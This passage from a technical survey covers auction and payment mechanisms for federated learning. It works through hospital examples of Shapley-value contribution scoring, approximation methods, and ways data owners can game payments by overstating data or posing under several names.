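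The time a phone takes for one pass over the data is inversely proportional to its processor speed, and the energy it uses is proportional to the square of that speed. A phone that can take twice as long can run at half the speed and use a quarter of the energy per pass. In the simulations, energy costs fell as the deadline grew from 100 to 500 time units.

Local accuracy, ε, is the share of the phone's local training error that may remain when it stops training, so despite the name, a smaller ε means more thorough training. The number of rounds the system needs is proportional to 1/(1 − ε), and the number of local passes in each round is proportional to log(1/ε).

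| ε | Rounds (relative) | Passes per round (relative) | Total passes (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

A smaller ε means that a phone does more work in each round but needs fewer rounds. Because phones upload once per round, a small ε suits a phone with a poor connection, while a larger one suits a phone with a weak processor.

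The base station ranks bids by net value per unit of radio resource, where net value is the station's value for the bid minus the claimed cost. It accepts bids in that order until one needs more radio resource than is left.

| Phone | Value | Cost | Units | Net value per unit | Result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 4 | 10 | Wins | 44 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 6 | Wins | 30 |
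| 3 | 45 | 25 | 5 | 4 | Loses | 0 |

Each winner receives its critical payment, which here is the highest bid that would still rank it above phone 3. For phone 1 that is 60 − 4 × 4 = 44.

The buyer's value is the weak part. Le and colleagues make it proportional to ε, but by their definition a larger ε means less careful training, so the auction as written favors phones that offer to train badly. Making the value proportional to 1 − ε would fix this, but their formula for the number of rounds also depends on the worst ε among the winners. If nine phones train to 0.1 and the tenth only to 0.9, the system needs ten relative rounds instead of 1.1. A sum of separate values cannot capture how one phone slows down all the others.

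Their proof of a bound on how far the greedy choice can fall below the best one also has a gap. It assumes the winners have used most of both resources when selection stops, but selection stops as soon as the next bid would push the total for either resource over its limit. With 100 channels and 100 antennas, a bid for 51 channels and one antenna could win, the next could be for 50 channels, and the auction would end with 99 antennas idle.

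In simulations with 10 to 50 phones, the greedy auction came fairly close to the best possible welfare, and the paper reports that it exceeded a fixed-price scheme by 400%. Part of that gap arises because the fixed-price scheme did not rank phones and served them in order of arrival until the channels ran out. The welfare figures also depend on the doubtful value formula, and the simulations did not train a model.

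### Designs from 2024 to 2026

*DualGFL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. Owners first form groups around nearby servers, and each group bids a price, qualities such as data volume and delivery time, and the bandwidth it wants. The central server computes an additive score for each bid, divides it by the bandwidth requested, and hires the groups with the highest results until it has enough or runs out of bandwidth.

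In the tests, the researchers trained a small network with two convolution layers on heavily skewed data. For comparison, they also ran random selection and an auction in the style of Le and colleagues, in which owners bid individually.

| Dataset | Random selection | Individual bids | Group bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.4% |
| Handwritten characters (EMNIST) | 82.9% | 74.9% | 83.7% |
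| CIFAR-10 | 73.5% | 73.9% | 75.2% |

The score used data size as its only measure of quality. On the handwritten characters, individual bidding picked owners with twice as much data as random selection did, but accuracy fell by 8 points. The auction worked as designed, so the result is a warning about the choice of score. Group bidding avoided the loss, perhaps because a group pools data from several owners, but its gain over random selection was small. Owners' average utility improved much more, by up to 12.5 times.

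Large groups also attracted free riders with little data, and the total score was highest when the groups had at most eight members. Chen and colleagues take the groups' prices from Che's formula for a single winner with no bandwidth limit, although their server hires three or five groups and ranks them by score per unit of bandwidth. Bidders in Chen's auction would have reason to add a larger mark-up and ask for less bandwidth, so the published prices are probably not an equilibrium.

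*A Multi-Dimensional Reverse Auction Mechanism for Volatile Federated Learning* (2024) takes into account that devices sometimes miss the deadline. Owners report their data size, training time per example and connection speed, and the server decides how many examples to buy from each. The chance that an owner finishes in time is

1 − e^(−λ × (T − ηx − α/R))

where T is the deadline, η the time per example, x the number of examples, α the size of the model and R the connection speed. The quantity in brackets is the time to spare, and λ describes random delays, which average 1/λ.

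Asking a slow phone for more data can yield less. Suppose the deadline is 40 seconds, each example takes 0.05 seconds to process, the upload takes 10 seconds, and random delays average 5 seconds. A request for 400 examples leaves 10 seconds to spare and succeeds 86% of the time, so the server can expect 346 examples. A request for 500 leaves only 5 seconds to spare and succeeds 63% of the time, so the server can expect 316.

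The server weights each owner's expected examples by the owner's reputation and buys examples in order of value per unit of cost. With a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, this auction gave 14.7% higher accuracy than a welfare-maximising auction that considered only timing, and 5.4% higher accuracy than one that considered reputation but not timing. Knowing the quality of an owner's data seems to have mattered more than knowing the owner's speed.

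In *Long-Term Client Selection for Federated Learning with Non-IID Data*, vehicles report their computing needs and radio conditions, and the server sets each one's bandwidth and number of training passes. Owners do not have to do the calculation that *FMore* expects of them, and the server can give more bandwidth to a vehicle with a weak signal. Because a false report distorts the allocation for everyone, the design adds VCG-style payments and a deposit to discourage false reports. The score favours vehicles whose data contains classes that earlier rounds used too little, so a vehicle can score high in one round and low in the next. The auction reached its target accuracy with 20% to 75% of the rounds and 32% to 87% of the energy that rival methods needed.

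Privacy can also be one of the resources. In *Privacy as Commodity*, each owner reports a privacy budget and the value it places on each unit of ε, the paper's privacy measure. The auction must give owners a reason to report both honestly.

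## Measuring each participant's contribution

A bid describes what an owner promises to supply. Once training is under way, the buyer can also estimate how much each owner improved the model, by comparing models built with and without that owner's updates. This contribution score comes too late to decide who wins the auction, but the buyer can use it in the next one. Tang and colleagues describe RRAFL, a reverse auction that chooses winners by reputation, which it computes from past contributions stored on a blockchain. Other designs pay owners according to their scores (see "When participants overstate their data").

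### Leave-one-out

The simplest score is the value that disappears when one owner leaves:

LOOᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i)

N is the set of all owners who trained, and v is the value of the model that a set of owners produces. Suppose the company has hired all three hospitals, A, B and C, and their model is worth 100, so v(N) = 100. Without A the model would be worth 75, so A scores 100 − 75 = 25. Without B it would be worth 90, so B scores 10, and without C it would be worth 80, so C scores 20.

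The scores add up to 55, which leaves 45 of the model's value unassigned. Leave-one-out scores each hospital as if it joined last, when the others' data already covers much of what it brings. If two owners have identical data, either could leave without any loss, so both score zero, even if the model would be worthless if both left.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, tested contribution scores by simulating eight data owners, removing them one by one from the highest score down, and recording how fast accuracy fell. If a score ranks the most useful owners highest, accuracy should fall quickly. When owners differed only in how much data they had, removing them by leave-one-out score reduced accuracy only slightly faster than removing them at random. The score did moderately well when owners held different mixes of classes, because each then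 had data that the others lacked.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a cooperative game, removes the dependence on who joins last by averaging over every order of joining. For the three hospitals, the calculation is:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 10 | 30 |
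| B, A, C | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| C, B, A | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| **Average** | **41.7** | **29.2** | **29.2** |

Every row adds up to 100, so the averages do too. The usual formula groups the orders by the set S of owners who joined before owner i:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

n is the number of owners and |S| is the size of the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S is B alone or C alone, and 1/3 when S is B and C together, so the formula gives A 60/3 + 30/6 + 50/6 + 25/3 = 41.7.

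The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the value of the full model.
- **Symmetry:** two owners who would add the same value to every group get the same score.
- **Null player:** an owner who adds nothing to any group scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if the value is the sum of two measures, each owner's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

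Efficiency lets a buyer divide a fixed sum with nothing left over, and the null-player condition means free riders are paid nothing. Additivity is more of a convenience, letting a buyer add new test data without recalculating the old scores, as Wei, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning*. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, consider additivity of little relevance to federated learning because owners' contributions are not independent. But the axiom concerns adding up measures of value, not owners, and the Shapley value can be used with overlapping data such as A's and B's.

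In Chen and colleagues' removal tests, the exact Shapley value was the best overall at finding the most useful owners. But it does not account for costs, so a high score does not mean an owner was worth hiring, as hospital B's case showed.

### Rebuilding models from stored updates

Calculating each owner's contribution exactly requires the value of every possible set of owners, and n owners form 2ⁿ sets. Three hospitals form eight sets and ten form 1,024, and each set except the empty one needs its own federated training. With ten owners and a small network for recognising handwritten characters, the calculation took Wei and colleagues about 27 hours. The owners have to do this extra training, so in an auction the buyer would have to pay them for it.

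*GTG-Shapley*, the work of Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), asks nothing more of the owners. The server keeps the updates they send anyway, and uses them to build approximate models for different sets. In each round it works as follows:

1. The server stores each owner's update Δᵢ, the difference between the model the owner returned and the model M it received.
2. It tests the shared model before and after the round. If the value has hardly changed, every owner scores zero for that round.
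3. Otherwise it draws an order of joining. Owners take turns in the first few places, so that each occupies them equally often, and chance decides the rest.
4. It adds the owners' updates one at a time and tests the rebuilt model after each addition. An owner's score for that order is the gain in value when its update joins.
5. Once the rebuilt model is nearly as good as the one from the full group, the server stops and gives the remaining owners zero for that order.
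6. It draws more orders until the average scores settle, then adds each owner's average to its total from earlier rounds.

The rebuilt model for a set S is

M_S = M + sum over the owners in S of (nᵢ / n_S) × Δᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of examples owner i holds and n_S is the total for the set. This is the same weighting as in federated averaging.

Step 3 gives each owner a turn in first place because the first owner in an order usually gets most of the credit. If the three hospitals' values came from one such round and the server happened to draw two orders that both began with A, A would score 60. With the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, each hospital goes first once, and the scores are 45, 26.7 and 28.3, already close to the exact ones. The early stop in step 5 introduces a small error. If the server ignores gaps below 12, it stops at 90 in the order A, C, B, and B gets zero instead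 of 10.

Steps 2 and 5 save time because testing takes far longer than rebuilding. Liu and colleagues found that an earlier method, which tests every set in every round, spent 98.5% of its time on tests. In their experiments, ten owners held images of handwritten digits, and *GTG-Shapley* was 7.4 times faster than the best rival when all owners had similar data. Its scores stayed within 0.01 of the exact ones by three measures of distance, except when owners held different mixes of digits.

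### How accurate the rebuilt models are

Later tests were less favourable. Wei and colleagues compared several methods with the exact Shapley value for ten owners, using handwritten characters and census records. They measured error relative to the size of the exact values, so a method that gave every owner zero would have an error of 1.

| Method | Characters: seconds | Characters: error | Census: seconds | Census: error |
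|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 95,985 | 0 | 28,983 | 0 |
| All rebuilt sets, every round | 3,764 | 0.83 | 5,575 | 3.83 |
| *GTG-Shapley* | 1,086 | 0.85 | 1,428 | 3.95 |
| IPSS | 568 | 0.02 | 206 | 0.08 |

*GTG-Shapley* is about as inaccurate as the method that tests every rebuilt set, so its sampling adds little error and most of the error must come from the rebuilding. The rebuilt model for hospital B alone starts each round from a shared model that A and C have already helped to train. It therefore measures what B's update did in that round, which may differ a good deal from what B could have achieved alone. Chen and colleagues attribute the modest results of both rebuilding methods in their removal tests to the same weakness.

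Unlike Wei and colleagues, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found that round-by-round scores from rebuilt models ranked owners in nearly the same order as the exact Shapley value. The rank correlation was 0.97 to nearly 1 in tests with nine owners and four image datasets. Part of the disagreement probably arises because Jaramillo Velez and colleagues rescale the scores before comparing them, while Wei and colleagues compare the raw amounts. Rebuilt models may therefore be adequate for ranking owners on some image tasks, but they are a doubtful basis for dividing money.

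### Newer ways to sample

IPSS, the method of Wei and colleagues, retrains models, but only for a few sets of owners. It relies on the observation that adding an owner changes a small group's model much more than a large group's. With ten owners and a budget of 32 sets, it evaluates the empty set, all ten single owners, 21 of the 45 pairs, and no larger sets.

If the company in the hospital market evaluated only single hospitals and pairs, and assumed that adding the third hospital gained nothing, A would score (60 + 40)/3 = 33.3, B 25.8 and C 22.5. B and C have equal Shapley values, but C scores lower here because its rare cases keep their value in larger groups, which this calculation ignores. IPSS is therefore likely to undervalue owners with unusual data. Its accuracy also varies, and with six owners and only eight sets evaluated, its error on handwritten characters was 0.49. IPSS needs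 far less retraining than an exact calculation, but the owners still have to do it.

FedOwen, from KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, samples groups instead of orders. Suppose every other owner joins with probability q, and let e(q) be the value that owner i would then add on average. Averaging e(q) over all q from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value exactly. For hospital A,

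e(q) = 60(1 − q)² + 80q(1 − q) + 25q²

because A adds 60 if neither B nor C is present, 30 or 50 if one of them is, and 25 if both are. The average is 41.7, and q = 0.5 alone already gives 41.25. The method tests groups in pairs that differ only in whether the owner is present, which reduces the random variation in the estimate.

The published algorithm appears to depart from this formula. It draws a group, adds the members in random order, and credits only those members, each for what it adds to the ones before it. In the hospital market, the scores would settle at 23.8, 17.9 and 16.3, which add up to 57.9 instead of 100. The shares are nearly right, though B comes out ahead of C. KhademSohi and colleagues report up to 23% higher model accuracy than rival methods for the same number of tests, but that gain also reflects their rule for choosing owners, so it is weak evidence about the scores.

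*Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) reports that sampling methods need roughly n(log n)² tests for n owners instead of 2ⁿ, with an error that the user can control. For 20 owners, that is a few hundred tests instead of about a million, provided the constant factor is modest.

### The test set and rare cases

Even an exact Shapley value depends on the data the buyer uses to test the models. Suppose C's data raises the model's accuracy on rare scans from 20% to 80% and leaves its accuracy on common scans unchanged. If 5% of the test scans are rare, C's data adds 3 percentage points to overall accuracy. If half are rare, it adds 30. Choosing the test set is therefore partly a decision about what the buyer values. Chen and colleagues recommend the macro F1 score for very unbalanced data because it averages the F1 scores of all classes with equal weight.

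Scoring owners round by round can also make rare data look harmful. An update from an owner whose data covers few classes can lower accuracy on the other classes in that round, which makes the owner's score negative. Tsai and colleagues saw a slower start with owners whose data was skewed, and a round-by-round score can reflect that start but leave out much of the later benefit. A buyer that drops low-scoring owners may then lose its only source of some classes.

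In KhademSohi and colleagues' method, the server usually picks the owners with the highest scores for the next round, after adding a bonus that is larger for owners it has rarely chosen. With a small probability, it picks at random instead. This gives undervalued owners another chance but does not correct their scores.

Buyers without a suitable test set can instead measure how closely an update points in the same direction as the combined update of all owners. Chen and colleagues found that this similarity worked well as the measure of value inside a Shapley calculation, as long as nobody tampered with the data. It did badly as a direct score for each owner, where Jaramillo Velez and colleagues found a rank correlation of at most 0.21 with Shapley values from rebuilt models. Direct scoring favours owners who resemble the majority, but Liu and colleagues argue that complementary data is often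 worth more. Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Evaluation of Heterogeneous Participants in Federated Learning via Prototypical Representations*, avoid a test set by tracking contributions class by class.

### Why scores change between runs

Measured contributions depend partly on chance, both in training (for example, in the starting parameters and the order of the examples) and in the sampling of Shapley values. They also depend on how the server combines updates. Geimer, Fiz and State (2024), in *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning*, simulated more than 20,000 federations of three or five owners using eight methods of combining updates. When owners had very unequal amounts of data, their rewards disagreed by more than 10% on average, even under the best-performing methods. No method was consistently the most accurate, so owners could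 argue for whichever one paid them most.

In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) likewise found that methods designed for uneven data or dishonest participants substantially distort leave-one-out and GTG-Shapley scores. One of these methods, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, so it may never use the update of an honest owner with unusual data.

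Averaging scores over many training runs can make them more stable. *FedRandom* (Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State, 2026) has the server pick one of five combining methods at random in each round, repeats the whole training 30 times and averages the scores. These scores varied at most a quarter as much as those from eight different methods, and were closer to the assumed true contributions in 33 of 36 settings. The paper reports that the distance to the true contributions fell by more than a third in half of all scenarios, but its detailed results show a fall that large in only three of the 36 settings, and a typical fall of about a tenth.

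Both studies by Geimer and colleagues treat the size of an owner's dataset as the owner's true contribution. This is reasonable when owners have similar mixes of classes, but then a buyer could simply pay by size. Thirty extra training runs also take a lot of compute, and averaging them does not remove any error the runs share.

Scoring each round separately also favors owners who train early, because most of the improvement comes in the first rounds. Suppose the first round raises accuracy from 10% to 70% and the tenth raises it from 90% to 91%. An owner that trains only in the first round shares 60 points of credit with the others in that round, while an owner with identical data that trains only in the tenth shares one point. The scores therefore satisfy the symmetry axiom within each round but not in total. *GTG-Shapley* may leave out the tenth round altogether, and some methods deliberately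 give early rounds more weight. A 2024 study by Geimer and colleagues found that the best round at which to stop counting varied from run to run without a clear pattern.

This matters little when a few hospitals all train in every round, but much more in auctions such as *FMore*, which choose new winners each round.

### Posing as two owners

Suppose two owners hold identical data, and either one's data alone produces a model worth 60. Each has a Shapley value of 30. If one of them registers under two names, the 60 is split among three participants, who get 20 each. The owner with two names collects 40 and the honest one 20, although the model has not improved. With nine names, the dishonest owner would collect 54.

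The trick also works when the data is not identical. If hospital A joined the company's market under two names, its combined score would rise from 41.7 to 47.5, and B and C would lose the difference. Geimer and colleagues (2024) cite joining as several participants as a reason the Shapley value's fairness properties matter. But one of those properties, the symmetry axiom, makes the trick work because it requires an equal score for every copy.

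Leave-one-out removes the incentive to submit duplicate data under false identities, because each copy scores zero. But it also gives nothing to honest owners whose data happens to match somebody else's. Checking identities is a better defence for a consortium of hospitals, and Jaramillo Velez and colleagues leave false identities out of their analysis of such consortia. Identity checks are much harder with millions of phones.

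Copying records within one dataset is less profitable. Chen and colleagues had one owner alter 30% of its data, in one case by duplicating records. The owner's Shapley value changed little on average, but its leave-one-out score changed erratically and often rose. Pejo and colleagues showed that owners can also raise their own scores, or lower a chosen rival's, by manipulating the updates they send.

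### Scores when the server cannot see the updates

Under secure aggregation, the server has the model from before and after the round but cannot rebuild the model for any other subset of participants, so none of the Shapley methods above works in its usual form.

Each owner also knows its own update, so it can subtract that update from the new model or add it alone to the old one. If the server shares the test set, the owner can calculate its own leave-one-out score and report it. The weakness is that owners could inflate the scores they report.

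Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores for this situation. *Fair-Private* averages what an owner adds when it joins last and when it joins first, then rescales the averages to sum to the value of the full model. For hospital A, the average is (25 + 60)/2 = 42.5. *Everybody-Else* scores each owner using the other owners' reports. Each owner reports how much better the full model is than one built from its own update alone, and how much the group achieves without its update. Both figures measure what the other owners achieved together, so the server splits the credit equally among them.

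| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Shapley value | 41.7 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Fair-Private | 41.5 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Everybody-Else | 35.4 | 32.3 | 32.3 |

*Fair-Private* comes very close to the Shapley value here because, with three owners, it leaves out only the middle step. *Everybody-Else* narrows the differences between owners and also pays those who add nothing. In an example from the paper, a useless owner receives 0.75 of a total value of 3. The designers of *Everybody-Else* accept this because a free rider can disguise itself by sending random noise anyway.

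The table below gives rank correlations with the exact Shapley value for nine owners, where 1 means an identical ranking.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Brain scans | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Tissue samples | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Both new scores clearly beat leave-one-out, but these results assume honest reports. *Fair-Private* still relies on owners to score themselves. Under *Everybody-Else* no owner reports on itself, but an owner can still gain by underreporting the others' contributions, because the scores always add up to the same total. If hospital A reported zero for both other hospitals, its share would rise from 35.4 to 50. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that owners can deflate their rivals' scores and suggest using the median report instead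 of the sum. With three hospitals this would not help, because each score comes from only two reports.

Other methods give up some privacy, computing time or generality. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) computes the scores under encryption, which tends to be slow. Group testing reveals the summed updates of selected subgroups, so each owner's update is hidden among fewer others. Quality inference compares rounds in which different owners took part, so it does not work if every owner trains in every round. *Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell Amat and Pejó, 2025) combines group testing and quality inference to score owners and detect misbehaviour. Trusted hardware, which Google uses for its keyboard, could in principle score individual updates without showing them to the server's operator.

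## When participants overstate their data

A payment rule that encourages owners to report their costs honestly can still reward them for lying about their data. Suppose hospital B bids its true cost of 15 but exaggerates its data, for example by counting duplicate scans or claiming rare cases it has never seen. The company believes the claim and raises its estimate for every set that includes B.

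| Hospitals | True value | Believed value | Total cost | Believed welfare | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50 | 70 | 15 | 55 | 35 |
| A and B | 80 | 95 | 35 | 60 | 45 |
| A and C | 90 | 90 | 30 | 60 | **60** |
| B and C | 75 | 100 | 25 | **75** | 50 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 115 | 45 | 70 | 55 |

The VCG auction now selects B and C. It pays B its bid of 15 plus the 15 of welfare that B appears to add, so B earns a profit of 15. It would have earned nothing by reporting honestly. A is no longer selected and loses its profit of 10. The company still pays 55 in total, but the model is worth 75 instead of 90, so welfare falls from 60 to 50.

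The overstatement works because B's VCG payment depends on its claim about its data, even though its own bid cancels out of the formula. The claim raised the value of the model from B and C by 25, and B's payment by the same amount. Critical payments have the same weakness, because an owner's highest winning bid rises with the value that the buyer expects from that owner.

### What the published proofs cover

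Jiao and colleagues treat an owner who reports too much data or too little skew as carrying out a poisoning attack, meaning sabotage of the model, and they assume that nobody attacks. But an owner may overstate its data to earn more money, with no wish to harm the model, and their auction would reward it for doing so. If the buyer already has 100 units of unskewed data, then under their formula five more units are worth 0.5 and ten more are worth 1.0. An owner with five units who claims ten therefore raises the highest bid with which it can win by about 0.5, many times what data and computation cost the owner in their simulations.

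The proof adapts a theorem about auctions for several identical items. A seller of ordinary goods who promises ten items has to hand over ten, but the buyer of federated training never sees the data, so a participant can overstate how much it has.

Zeng and colleagues prove that *FMore* is incentive compatible by considering a device that declares less than it will supply. Its costs stay the same but it earns fewer points, so it is less likely to win. By the same reasoning, a device that declares more than it will supply earns extra points at no extra cost, so it is more likely to win. In their example, device C offered 3,500 training examples and came fourth. If it had claimed 3,900, its score would have risen from 0.133 to about 0.18, enough to take the last winning place from device A.

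The auction's blacklist helps only if the buyer notices that 400 examples are missing, which is much harder than noticing a slow connection. A blacklisted device could also return under a false name.

Cong, Yu and colleagues say that nothing guarantees truthful reports of data quality, yet their proof for Fair-VCG assumes that no owner can report better data than it has. The proof uses this assumption twice, to ensure that an honest owner can supply whatever a dishonest report would have promised, and that the part of the payment that rises with reported quality is highest when the report is honest.

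### Fines for missing data

In Cong, Weng and colleagues' procurement auction, each data owner reports its cost and its capacity, which is the most data it can supply. The auctioneer decides how much of that capacity to use. To discourage owners from overstating their capacity, it heavily fines any owner that cannot deliver the amount requested.

The proof has two cases. If the auctioneer requests more data than the owner has, the fine leaves the owner worse off than if it had been honest. If the auctioneer requests no more than the owner has, the owner can deliver but gains nothing from the lie, because the auctioneer could have requested the same amount after an honest report. For example, an owner with 6,000 scans could claim 10,000 and receive a request for 5,000, but it would be no better off than if it had told the truth.

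All this assumes that the auctioneer detects every shortfall. The capacity in their model covers data quality as well as size, and they leave measuring quality as a separate problem.

The size of the fine depends heavily on how often a buyer catches liars. Suppose the company catches B with a probability of 10%, after B has spent 15 on training, and then withholds the payment and adds a fine. Lying stops being worthwhile only when the fine exceeds 120:

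0.9 × 15 = 0.1 × (15 + 120)

That is more than the best possible model is worth. If the company caught half of all liars, withholding the payment would be enough.

Large fines also deter honest owners when the test makes mistakes. Hospital A earns 10 when all goes well but would lose 140 if the company wrongly accused it, so it would do better to stay out if that happened more than once in 15 auctions. Hospitals could pay such a fine, but phone owners would probably have to leave a deposit, which few would do to earn a few cents.

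### Paying for the value that results

Another remedy is to choose the winners by their reported data but calculate payments after training, using the model's actual value. If B lies and the company hires B and C, the model is worth 75. B then receives 75 − 10 − 60 = 5, where 10 is C's cost and 60 is the best welfare without B. B's cost is 15, so lying leaves B with a loss of 10.

Under this rule, an owner's profit is the welfare that the chosen set actually produces, minus an amount that depends only on other owners' reports. If the others report honestly, an owner does best by reporting honestly too, because the auctioneer can then find the best set. Paying owners at the end of training is not enough on its own. Jiao and colleagues do this too, but their auction fixes the amounts beforehand.

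For this calculation, the buyer needs only the value of the final model, which is easier to measure than each owner's contribution. But it must measure that value accurately. If it judged the model to be worth 87 instead of 75, B would receive 17 and lying would be profitable again. The same is true of any overestimate of more than 10.

The company might also cheat by understating the model's value, since each euro of understatement reduces every winner's payment by a euro. With A and C as winners, it would save 20 euros by reporting a value of 80 instead of 90, so owners would want somebody else to run the test.

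One owner's lies also hurt honest owners. After B's false claim, the best welfare without C appears to be 60, because the company overrates the model from A and B. C would receive 75 − 15 − 60 = 0 for work that cost it 10, while the company would get a model worth 75 for a total payment of 5. A hospital that joins such an auction is therefore safe from loss only if it can trust the other hospitals.

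Paying the winners according to their contribution scores would stop an owner from raising its pay by exaggerating its data, except by winning a place it does not deserve. But it would also remove the reason to be honest about costs. Suppose the company still selects the set with the highest value minus bids, then divides the model's whole value among the winners by their Shapley values. If B bids zero, the set of all three hospitals appears to give a welfare of 70, more than the 60 from A and C, so the company hires all three. B receives 29.2 and makes a profit of 14.2, while welfare falls from 60 to 55.

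If the company shared out only half the value, B would receive 14.6, just less than its cost of 15, and would have no reason to bid low. But the company would need to know B's cost to know that half was the right fraction. It doesn't need to know this under the VCG rule with the realised value. If B bid zero under that rule, it would receive 100 − 30 − 60 = 10 and lose 5.

### Reputation

A buyer that runs many auctions can also punish a lie by refusing to hire the liar again. *A Survey on Federated Learning Systems* (2019) describes a scheme by Kang and colleagues that chooses workers by reputation. The scheme uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a worker into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, to distinguish a worker with no history from one with a mixed history. A blockchain stores the records so that nobody can alter them or deny having made them. RRAFL, the reputation-based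 reverse auction mentioned earlier, takes the same general approach.

The threat of a ban works only on owners who expect to win honestly. Suppose that after each auction there is an 80% chance that the company will hold another one. Hospital A earns 10 whenever it wins, so its expected future profit is 10 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 40, which is too much to risk for a one-time gain of 15. B never wins when it is honest, so it has no future profit to lose and will take the 15 and accept the ban.

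A buyer must also decide what reputation to give newcomers. If it is good, a banned owner can return under a new name, but if it is bad, honest newcomers may never get the chance to build a record. Hospitals have names and licences that are hard to change, so reputation works better for them than for phones.

### FAIR

*FAIR* (Deng, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) goes further and does not ask owners about quality. The buyer predicts the quality of each owner's next update from the quality of earlier ones, and the owner bids only a price. *Improving Federated Learning With Quality-Aware User Incentive and Auto-Weighted Model Aggregation* (Deng, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) attributes differences in quality to the amount of training data, mislabelled examples and skew. Past results could predict quality more accurately than even an honest report of these factors, and could be harder to fake.

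As Tu and colleagues describe the system, in each round the buyer predicts every owner's quality and runs a reverse auction to get the greatest total quality its budget allows. It then filters out poor updates and averages the rest. According to *Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023), the payments are based on Myerson's theorem, the source of the critical payments described earlier. The theorem applies because cost is the only number each owner can still hide.

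Deng and colleagues tested the system on images of handwritten digits, clothing and house numbers, and on CIFAR-10. Tu and colleagues report that the system improved the performance of a ResNet, a common type of image network, by 68.9% over two simpler rules, one that fills the budget greedily and one that takes the lowest bids first. This large gain comes from the auction and the filter together. A buyer that kept its old auction and added only the filter might get a good part of it.

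Predictions from past scores have weaknesses. An owner with a good record can do little work for a while and still have a high predicted score. If the buyer averages the last five scores, and they were all 10, a round of no work lowers the prediction only to 8. Scores also depend on who else was in the group. Hospital B adds much more when it trains alone than when it joins A and C, so a score earned in a weak group overstates what the owner would add to a strong one. And the filter, like Krum, may discard the updates of an honest owner with rare cases.

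### Work that the server cannot see

An owner with excellent data can still do poor work. *Truthful Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning with Crowdsourced Data Labeling* (Zhao, Gong and Mao, 2023) studies owners who have to label their own images by hand before training. The server doesn't see whether an owner saves effort by guessing the labels or by using fewer examples in each training step than requested, or whether it multiplies its update by some factor before sending it.

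Their mechanism, LCEME, announces a formula before training and pays each owner afterwards:

reward = fixed amount − Φ × loss of the final model

The loss measures the final model's error on test data. The server chooses Φ separately for each owner so that extra effort stops being worthwhile exactly at the level the server wants.

Suppose the server's target for an owner is 50 examples per step, and each of these examples costs the owner 0.1 over all of training. Smaller batches make the updates noisier, which adds an error roughly inversely proportional to the batch size. The server sets Φ so that this error reduces the owner's reward by 250 divided by the batch size.

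| Examples per step | Reward lost through noise | Cost of computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 | **10** |
| 100 | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |

Guessed labels raise the loss and so reduce the reward, and the same Φ must be large enough for that reduction to exceed the cost of labelling. To get honest labels, the server may have to buy more computation than it wants, because Φ grows with the square of the batch size it assigns. Multiplying an update by any factor other than 1 also raises the upper bound that Zhao, Gong and Mao prove for the loss, so an owner does best to send its true update.

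In simulations, ten data owners trained a model on handwritten digits. When two of them guessed their labels or sent scaled updates, the model's loss rose and its accuracy fell. An owner who followed instructions earned more than one who did either.

The server has to know each owner's labelling and computing costs. The researchers defend this assumption by pointing to market prices, such as a typical ten cents for labelling an image on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They leave private costs to later work, so their mechanism deals with hidden work but not with cost bids. Their proof also requires a loss function with a single well-behaved minimum, which neural networks generally lack, and it shows only that honesty is best when everyone else is honest.

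The number of owners is a harder problem, because each owner's reward depends on the whole group's model, and an individual's influence on that model shrinks as the group grows. When owners take one step per round, as in the simulations, Φ is inversely proportional to the square of the owner's weight in the average. Going from 10 equal owners to 100 therefore multiplies Φ by 100 if nothing else changes. It also magnifies the effect of luck on the reward, and the design needs only a single test example to measure the loss. Ten hospitals might accept that, but the payment to one phone among thousands would depend mostly on luck.

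### Updates that pull the model

Owners who use the finished model have another reason to tamper with their updates, because they want the model to fit their own data better. Suppose the three hospitals train a model that predicts one number, the average recovery time in days. The true averages are 10 for A, 10 for B and 22 for C, so the shared estimate is 14 if all three report honestly. If C doubles its updates, it counts as two hospitals and the estimate becomes 16.

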